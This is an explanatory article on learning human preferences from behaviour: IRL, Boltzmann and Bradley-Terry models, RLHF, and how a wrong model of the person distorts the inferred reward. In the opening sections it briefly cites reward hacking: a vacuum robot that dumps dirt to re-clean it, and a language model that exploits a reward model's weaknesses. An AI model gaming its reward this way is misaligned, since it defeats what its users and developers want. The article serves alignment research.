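# Learning preferences with a wrong model of the person

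## How machines infer preferences from behaviour, and how the model of the person can be wrong

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour, which may be their choices, demonstrations, orders or ratings. Engineers use it because they often make mistakes when they write a goal by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. For other tasks, it is unclear how to write the goal at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where the goal would have to be a score calculated from a robot's sensor readings.

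Preferences cannot be observed directly, so a machine has to infer them from behaviour. To do this, it needs an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Researchers call this assumption the human model, or behavioural model.

### From behaviour to reward

A reward function scores situations or actions and represents what the person wants. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later reward usually counts for less, and the discount factor sets how much less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from samples of somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, and they assumed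 that the person acts optimally. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is often unrealistic, because people make mistakes and have limited information.

Many later methods therefore use the human model as a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed behaviour given some candidate reward function. Bayes' rule does the rest:

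P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to each reward function before it has any data, and the left-hand side is the posterior. A method that needs less computation drops the prior and picks the reward function under which the behaviour is most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate. In both methods, the data affect the result only through the likelihood.

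The most common likelihood is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance that a person picks option c from a set of options as

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks what is better for them. Suppose one of two options is better by 1 unit of reward. At β = 0 the person picks it half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. The formula has a justification beyond convenience: if all one knows is that a person's choices come within some margin of the best reward on average, it is the distribution that assumes the least else.

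Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown, and pressing a robot's off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on.

With only two options, A and B, the sum has two terms. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

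This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reaches it from the other end. Each item has a positive strength p, item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j), and writing each strength as the exponential of a score produces the same curve. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since a gap in Elo points predicts how often one player beats the other. Rearranged, the formula reads

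ln(P / (1 − P)) = β·(r(A) − r(B))

so the odds of a choice reveal the gap between two rewards and nothing about their level. Adding ten points to every option would leave all the choices as they were.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this two-option case. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. A policy acts. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the clip they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its scores to make those picks as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, and the policy trains on these scores. With about an hour of human time, the system taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

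*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a similar standard sequence for chat assistants. Developers fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote, fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step includes a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model, because a language model optimised hard for the reward model's score can exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

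### Where the errors can sit

A learner is misspecified when the process that produced the data is not among those it considers possible. Such a learner may well settle on one answer, but that answer may be wrong. Ambiguity is a different problem, in which two reward functions may lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then even a learner with a perfect human model cannot tell them apart.

Skalse and Abate think that, outside very narrow domains, any model of how preferences produce behaviour will be somewhat wrong. They remark that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

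The set of preferences the learner considers may leave out something the person cares about. If the learner scores lunches only by price and taste, and the person also cares about health, it will never learn that health matters, however many lunches it observes. Skalse and Abate cite a result that optimising a reward function that omits some of the features that matter can, under certain assumptions, produce behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the person's own standard. They also cite natural preference structures that no reward function can express.

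The assumed rule linking preferences to choices can also be wrong. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but many experiments have found that people discount steeply over short delays and often care about risk. Boltzmann rationality is also an odd model of a fallible person, because it allows for mistakes in choosing between options but not in judging their value. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, a person could follow the formula exactly only if they knew the exact value of every option.

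The learner can also be wrong about the world, or about the person's situation in it. Somebody who buys crisps because the salad had sold out reveals very little about their preferences, but a learner that believes both were available will infer that they prefer crisps. Jeon and colleagues flag this risk for every kind of feedback in which the options are implicit. Errors about how the world works have the same effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that cannot observe the full state of its surroundings and must estimate it with an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates add a separate term to the error in the learned reward, alongside the usual sampling error. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but the other term shrinks only when the learner's model of the world improves.

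### A habit read as a taste

A person chooses between crisps and salad every day at lunch. They take crisps 80% of the time out of habit, though on reflection they prefer salad and would say so if asked. A learner observes these choices and models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

The odds of choosing crisps are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of crisps, although the true gap favours salad. The standard error of the estimate after n choices is 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.79 after 10 choices, 0.25 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. After 10 lunches the usual 95% interval is about −0.16 to 2.94, so the data are still consistent with a slight preference for salad. After 1,000 lunches the interval is 1.23 to 1.54, which is far from the true gap.

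The error gets worse when an assistant acts on it. The person had salad one day in five, but an assistant that orders lunch to maximise the inferred reward will order crisps every day.

Changing β does not help. The inferred gap is ln 4 divided by β, so a lower β makes it larger and a higher β makes it smaller, but any positive β still favours crisps. Allowing for random error does not help either. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is a sensible correction for people who sometimes press the wrong key. Applied to the lunches, this assumption raises the estimate from ln 4 to ln 5, about 1.61, because the learner now treats some of the salad choices as accidents. A habit pushes choices in one direction, so a model that allows only for symmetrical noise attributes the habit's effect to the reward.

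A better human model would include a habit term, so that the log-odds of choosing crisps equal the reward gap plus the strength of the habit. The observed log-odds of 1.39 then fit both a habit of 2 with a reward gap of −0.61 (salad preferred) and no habit with a gap of 1.39 (crisps preferred). The learner cannot tell from the lunches alone which is right, so ambiguity has replaced misspecification. This is an improvement because the learner no longer rules out the truth, but it now needs other information to identify it.

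Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to supply such information for chat models. They simulate raters who favour an answer that shows a cognitive bias over the correct one by 3 to 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting would score the biased answer ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. A second language model judges how likely each recorded choice is to reflect a bias, and the method lowers β for the suspect choices. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β, without losing performance on unrelated tasks.

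In the lunch example, the estimated gap changes sign if the learner gives each choice of salad more than four times the β of each choice of crisps. But someone has to know that crisps are the habit. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples for each type of bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. Their questions also came with correct answers to check against, which a preference between two lunches does not.

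### What a wrong model converges to

The growing certainty in the lunch example is an instance of a general theorem. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability the hypothesis gives.

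Suppose the learner allows only two hypotheses, A and B, whose divergences from the truth are D(A) and D(B). Each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the probability A gave it divided by the probability B gave it. Over t observations, the logarithm of the odds therefore changes by roughly t × (D(B) − D(A)). If A is even slightly closer to the truth than B, the odds in its favour grow without limit, even if A is false.

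The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give numbers that also work for the lunches. Suppose the person takes crisps two times in three, but the learner believes that people are either keen on crisps and take them four times in five, or indifferent and take them half the time. In natural logarithms, the divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the predicted behaviour is about 0.049 for the keen type and 0.057 for the indifferent type. The difference is so small that the indifferent type can seem more likely by chance for thousands of lunches, but the learner eventually becomes certain that the person is keen and takes crisps four times in five, which is more often than the person actually does.

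Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses it started with, so it also has no step for rejecting a model that fits badly. Suppose the learner in the same notes believes that a signal shows "a" with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the state of the world, and then sees fifty a's in a row. Even under the better hypothesis, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 70,000. The learner still becomes almost certain of that hypothesis, because the run is far less likely under the other one, and it continues to expect an occasional "b". A statistician would reject the model at this point.

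Berk notes a limit of the theorem, which is that several hypotheses may tie for closest, and the posterior need not settle on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe. Halbert White proved a similar result in 1982 for learners that use maximum likelihood, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) recounts.

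In preference learning, the "closest" hypothesis is the one whose predictions best match the person's behaviour. In the original lunch example, the winning hypothesis has a gap of ln 4, which predicts that the person chooses crisps exactly 80% of the time, as they do. Its divergence is therefore zero, even though it is wrong about which lunch the person prefers.

### Good predictions, wrong values

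In an essay that the AI Alignment Forum republished in 2018, Steinhardt and Evans object to careless uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) mainly because a misspecified model trained only to predict actions can predict them well and still infer the person's values badly. Machine learning is good at getting observable quantities right, but human values are a hidden variable in the model.

A learner can be wrong about what a person is able to do. If it wrongly believes that someone could take an action, it may conclude that they strongly prefer not to take it. Recognising actions also involves assumptions. If a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit hits back by reflex, it is contentious whether the blow shows anything about the pilot's values. An off-the-shelf system for labelling actions in video builds in an answer to this question before the learner infers any preferences.

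A learner can also infer the wrong preferences when it misjudges what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone might take a drug that is widely known not to work because they believe in it, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

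Long-term plans are the hardest case. Suppose a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong, it scores 98 and the first model is selected. If a shortcut to the goal later opens up, the selected model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

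One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this. People studying behave differently in detail from people pottering about for fun, so a model that included the person's goal should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable and answer with a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated sentences as flat strings of words predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory favours the trees. This analogy from another field shows that the deeper model can predict less well, but not how often this happens with people.

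Their example of Bob does not depend on it. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risk or thinks relapse inevitable. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts him accurately in a wide range of imagined circumstances, so more varied data would not refute it either. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. They draw on what they know about addiction, and that knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption. (Later work has proved that in some settings a human model that predicts people better leads to worse inferences about what they want.)

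The essay mentions learning from the choices people make after reflection, when they have had time, advice or a trial period, as a possible solution. This would work for the lunches, but it needs a rule for deciding which choices count as reflective. Steinhardt and Evans consider it an open problem to turn such ideas into safe and practical algorithms.

### Letting the person teach

So far, the machine has only observed the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make them both players in a single game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is also known as the assistance game. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for how the state changes after both have acted, a discount factor, and a reward function with a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a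 prior over it, which the person also knows. At every step, both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward.

Plain IRL leaves unclear whether a robot should adopt the person's goal as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not start trying to get coffee for itself. The shared reward in the assistance game settles this by making the robot's objective that the person gets what they want, and the robot learns about θ in order to achieve that.

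It also gives both players a reason to communicate, even though the rules don't mention teaching or learning. Both earn more when the robot knows θ, so the robot gains by watching closely or asking, and the person may accept a small loss now to help it learn. In an example from the paper, a person makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

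Say θ is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own output is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

The robot in this example runs ordinary IRL. It assumes that the person acts as an expert would with nobody watching, so when the person chooses one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5. This inference is false but harmless, because the person knows how the robot reasons and chose the action with that in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to deliberately break the assumption of expert demonstration.

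"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that its best pair of policies assumes the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the person learns the reward parameters θ, which is not feasible with real people. In practice, the robot has to guess how the person is playing, and that guess is itself a model of the person.

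## Reading a short-sighted or biased demonstrator as a rational one

The most common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the person plans well apart from random mistakes. But people also plan badly in systematic ways, such as looking only a few steps ahead or counting on being lucky. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measures how such biases affect reward inference, both when the learner models the bias correctly and when it assumes Boltzmann rationality.

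All the people in these experiments are simulated. Nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the inferred one against it, and working it out from the person's behaviour would require the same assumptions that are being tested.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

A planner scores each situation by what it can lead to. The standard formula, the Bellman equation, sets the value of situation s to

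V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

For each action a, the sum is an average over the possible next situations s′, weighted by their probabilities P. The quantity averaged is the immediate reward r plus the next situation's value multiplied by the discount factor γ. A computer starts with arbitrary values and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues make a biased planner by changing only one part of the formula.

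| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average that favours better actions, with strength β | Random mistakes |
| Probabilities P | Raise each to the power n, then rescale | Illusion of control (n above 1) |
| Probabilities P | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | Optimism (ω above 0) or pessimism (ω below 0) |
| Reward r | Compress large amounts, weight losses separately | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
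| Reward plus future value | Take the larger of the two, with adjustable weights | Caring only about the peak of an experience |
| Discounting | Lower γ, or stop after h rounds of the formula | Myopia |

If an action works 80% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as if it worked 94% of the time. An optimist with ω = 1 who faces a fair coin flip between outcomes worth 1 and 0 plans as if the good outcome had a 73% chance. A myopic person with h = 4 counts rewards up to four steps away and ignores any beyond that.

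### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues first gave the learner the correct model of each bias. Their small, random test worlds had ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and updated by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Before seeing any steps, a learner that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

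Surprisingly, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the learner inferred preferences better than it did from a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths, particularly the extreme ones, made inference worse, so bias does not always help.

Behaviour reveals a preference only if people with different preferences behave differently, and rational people with different preferences often behave the same way. Suppose a person chooses between an action worth θ, where θ is 1, 2, 3 or more, and an action worth nothing. A rational person takes the first action whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so a learner can infer θ from how often they make mistakes. To do this, the learner has to know β. It also needs a lot of data, because the frequencies get closer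 together as θ grows.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into a lane that has two slower cars, and the learner considers four reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about keeping to a target speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead, and who cares enough about speed, swings off the road to overtake the car in front. Knowing the reward function exactly would reduce the learner's log loss by ln 4, or about 1.39. Watching the three-step driver reduced it by 0.696, the five-step driver by 0.562 and the seven-step driver by 0.004.

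Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The overtaking manoeuvre could be dangerous on a real road, so it would be sensible to try this in a simulator first.

### The cost of the default model

Chan and colleagues then compared the correct human model with a standard Boltzmann model (β = 10 in the random worlds). In both the random worlds and the car, the damage from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases. The Boltzmann learner could even do worse than a learner that skipped inference and kept its prior, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. If the probability a learner gives the truth falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, its loss rises from 4.2 to 6.9.

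A small gridworld shows how the error arises. The person walks on a five-by-five grid of ice with some holes, which lose the person 10 points, and two reward squares, one in the upper part of the grid and one in the lower part, each worth between 0 and 4. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The person looks at most four steps ahead. Only the lower reward square is that close to the start, so they walk to it, whatever the upper one is worth. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality assumes the person considered both squares, so it concludes that the lower reward can't be much smaller than the upper one.

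A rough calculation can ignore the slipping and the discounting, and treat the walk as a single choice at β = 1. If the upper square is really worth 4 and the lower one 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will choose the lower square only 4.7% of the time. If both squares are worth 1, it predicts that they will choose it half the time. Each walk to the lower square therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "both are worth 1" by about 10.5, and three walks multiply them by more than 1,000. Under the correct model, both hypotheses predict the same walk, so the odds don't change. An assistant that trusted the Boltzmann model would take the person to the nearer square, for 1 point instead of 4.

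In this same grid, a person's short sight can be useful to a learner that models it correctly. A rational person always detours around a hole to reach a large reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything. A learner that knows this person's horizon can therefore tell whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing, which it couldn't learn by watching the rational person.

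The human model need not be exact. In many of the tests, a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. So did a learner that attributed the person's myopia to heavy discounting when it came from a cut-off horizon, or the reverse. It would take theorems to establish how far a small error can distort the reward in general. The simulated people had only one bias each, while real people have a mixture, probably including some that nobody has discovered. Using the right type of bias also requires knowing that the person in the grid is short-sighted and doesn't just like the lower square.

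### Can the bias be learned from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't work out both a person's biases and their reward function from behaviour alone. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all of the person's biases. Their result holds even when the learner is given the person's exact policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

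Suppose a person values soup at 2, salad at 1 and crisps at 0, and always picks the best dish on the menu. Someone who values soup at −2, salad at −1 and crisps at 0, and always picks the *worst* dish, would make the same choices: soup whenever there is soup, and salad when the choice is salad or crisps. Observing choices from more menus would not reveal which description is correct. But an assistant that believed the second description and tried to serve the person well would bring crisps every time.

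Other ways of splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function fit just as well. One planner ignores rewards and repeats what the person does, so it fits with any reward function. Another maximises immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Under this second split, nobody ever makes a mistake, and the person who eats crisps out of habit is read as wanting to eat them.

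Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but this rule can't reliably tell the true planner and reward function from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Reversing the pair adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

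If a planner and reward function fit the person's behavior, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy. That takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A silly answer, such as a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that just repeats the policy, needs only the policy and a line or two of code, so it is close to the simplest answer possible.

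A sensible account of a real person probably needs much more. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to cover how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a definition of a mistake, and people's judgements about that differ between cultures and can change when someone argues with them.

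Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture with qualitative support. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Neither point makes simplicity a workable method, because the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, and whoever designed the special language would already need to know the answer.

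One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. A weak assumption, that people are at least slightly competent at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the person who always picks the worst dish. Telling a habit of eating crisps from a taste for them requires further assumptions, because a fairly competent person could have either.

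### Learning a bias across many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few such assumptions as they could. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. To match the person's policies, one can adjust the network if the rewards are known, or the rewards if the network is fixed.

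Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is already strong, since people may have different habits of thought for different tasks, but it still doesn't rule out someone who gets everything backwards in every task. They therefore tried two ways of strengthening it.

In one method, Shah and colleagues gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The learner used these to train the planning network before inferring the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other method, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

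They tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids: an optimal planner and five biased ones, each with and without random noise. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by optimizing it. A learner that assumed an optimal demonstrator averaged 67%, and one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator averaged 80%. Learning the planner from known rewards gave about 90%, and learning it by assuming the demonstrator was near-optimal gave about 86%.

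All four learners used the neural network, which only approximates good planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, a learner with an exact planner scored 98%, against about 87% for both methods that learned the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more mixed. The learner with the exact planner scored between 87% and 99% on the biased demonstrators without noise, although it had the wrong model of them. On some of the noisy demonstrators it scored only 9%, and its average over all 12 was 72%, well below the learned planners. Random noise lowered this learner's score much more than the systematic biases did, at least in grids where the task is mostly to find the best square.

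The starting assumption of near-optimality was essential. Without it, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, scoring an average of 3% of the maximum in one version and −4% in another. Yet the version that scored 3% was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves correctly, compared with 64% when the network started from near-optimal planning. This fits Steinhardt and Evans's earlier warning that a model can predict well while its inferred values are badly wrong.

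### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists who study choices over time have met the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a world with ten situations and two actions, a person's policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns that determine this policy: the discount factor, the rewards, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads.

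The usual remedy in economics is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. With enough data, a researcher can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. This assumption is false for the optimist and the person with an illusion of control.

Researchers can also fix the rewards and solve for the beliefs. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can then use the directions of players' serves to infer how players think each serve affects their chances of winning.

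If the beliefs and the discount factor are known, knowing the reward of one action in every situation is enough to infer the other rewards from behaviour. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, that action was to stop reading, and its reward was assumed to be zero. Rawat and Rust stress that such an assumption is risky. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, and may fail only when someone uses it to predict what people will do after a change.

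More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. If a person acts in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, their behaviour identifies the reward function up to a constant. Observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factor. These results assume the planning rule is known, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which is about an unknown planning rule.

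### People who overlook things

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may be brave, or may not have noticed it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans well for a simplified picture of the road. The driver tends to include objects that matter for the plan and leaves out others because each one takes some attention. The driver also has personal biases, such as a tendency to ignore ice.

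They first checked whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by adding a liking for ice to the true reward. In their example it couldn't. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best-fitting IRL policy mostly used the first patch, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A researcher could tell from this poor fit that something was missing, but would get no such warning from a wrong model that fit perfectly.

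Banerjee and colleagues can identify the attention biases because they assume that the reward is known, along with a list of biases the driver might have. In a simple driving grid, they recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the driver usually attends to it whatever their bias. The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from real recordings, with about 12 minutes of driving per driver, although the drivers whose biases it recovered were again simulated. Inferring rewards and attention together remains future work.

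### People who are still learning

So far, the person's bias has stayed the same, but it can change as they learn what they like. Somebody new to a streaming service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their settled taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies when an observer who sees only the choices can still recover the preferences.

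One assumption is that the person improves over time, so that their average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the best action but little else. For example, a person who takes the first action every time may value only that action or value all actions equally, since they lose nothing in either case. A rational person's choices are uninformative for the same reason. Knowing the best action may be enough for an assistant that only has to repeat it, but it won't help when that action is unavailable.

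The observer can do better if the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current reward estimates, and these estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. It counts how often the person has taken each action over the whole history and inverts the Boltzmann formula to infer the rewards. Early mistakes matter less as the history grows, so the inferred rewards approach the true ones up to a constant. The observer must know β, and the guarantee gets weaker the less often the person takes their rarest action.

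The important assumption here is that experience eventually corrects the person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people for whom it may not. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. The user has a confirmation bias, so the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The paper proves that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has a positive chance of sticking with an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, the biased user lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one over 1,000 rounds.

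They also prove that an observer who sees only choices can't detect a simpler bias, in which the user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the user perceives half of all failures as successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user would behave identically if those were the true rates. Statistical classifiers trained on thousands of simulated histories did no better than chance at telling such pairs of users apart.

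Confirmation bias becomes identifiable if the observer can interfere with the outcomes and make one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. A gentler version, in which the observer waits for the user to pick the option voluntarily, took 27 rounds.

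The test relies on the bias growing with confidence. It can't detect bias in a user who perceives every failure correctly but misses a fixed share of the successes, because they see a forced failure just as an unbiased user would. Nobody yet knows whether passive observation alone could detect confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the test for real products. They expect that 16 failures in a row would drive users away, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They would restrict such studies to low-stakes settings where people have consented and the counter-evidence can be verified.

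## How far a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward

Even a learner that knows which biases a person has will get their strength slightly wrong. If these small mistakes cause only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology will gradually produce better assistants. But Skalse and Abate warn that if small mistakes can cause large errors, the problem may be practically insurmountable.

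Two groups have studied this question mathematically and reached opposite conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic that better human models will lead to better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their theorems are compatible because the two groups measure error differently and consider different sets of reward functions.

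### An error built around the data

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, which the learner estimates by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one.

Hong and colleagues first prove a pessimistic result about tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any human model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is the one this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error.

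An example in their appendix shows how a small error in the human model can greatly distort the inferred reward. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is true unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the person gives a billion times the usual weight to a tiny interval around one particular number, say 0.99. Suppose the learner sees the person pick 0.99 once. The learner infers that θ is close to 1. Someone who knew about the exception would infer that θ is close to 0, since only a person with such a low θ is so strongly drawn to 0.99.

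The quirk counts as a small error because the interval can be extremely narrow. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the Boltzmann model is about 0.01.

The general proof puts a quirk like this at every action in the dataset, so whoever designs the person must see the data first and leave all the neighbouring actions unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and their example supports them. After 10,000 choices, the learner would have seen about six numbers near 0.99. The rest would be spread out as the Boltzmann model predicts for θ near 0, so the learner's estimate would be nearly right. The proof also needs continuous actions. With only two lunches on the menu, such a quirk at either one would noticeably change the person's overall behaviour.

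### When a small error does little damage

Hong and colleagues then prove a guarantee that holds on average over datasets:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually encounters, so errors about other situations don't count. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)·θ², so the curve can't have two peaks. Once an increase in θ has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla.

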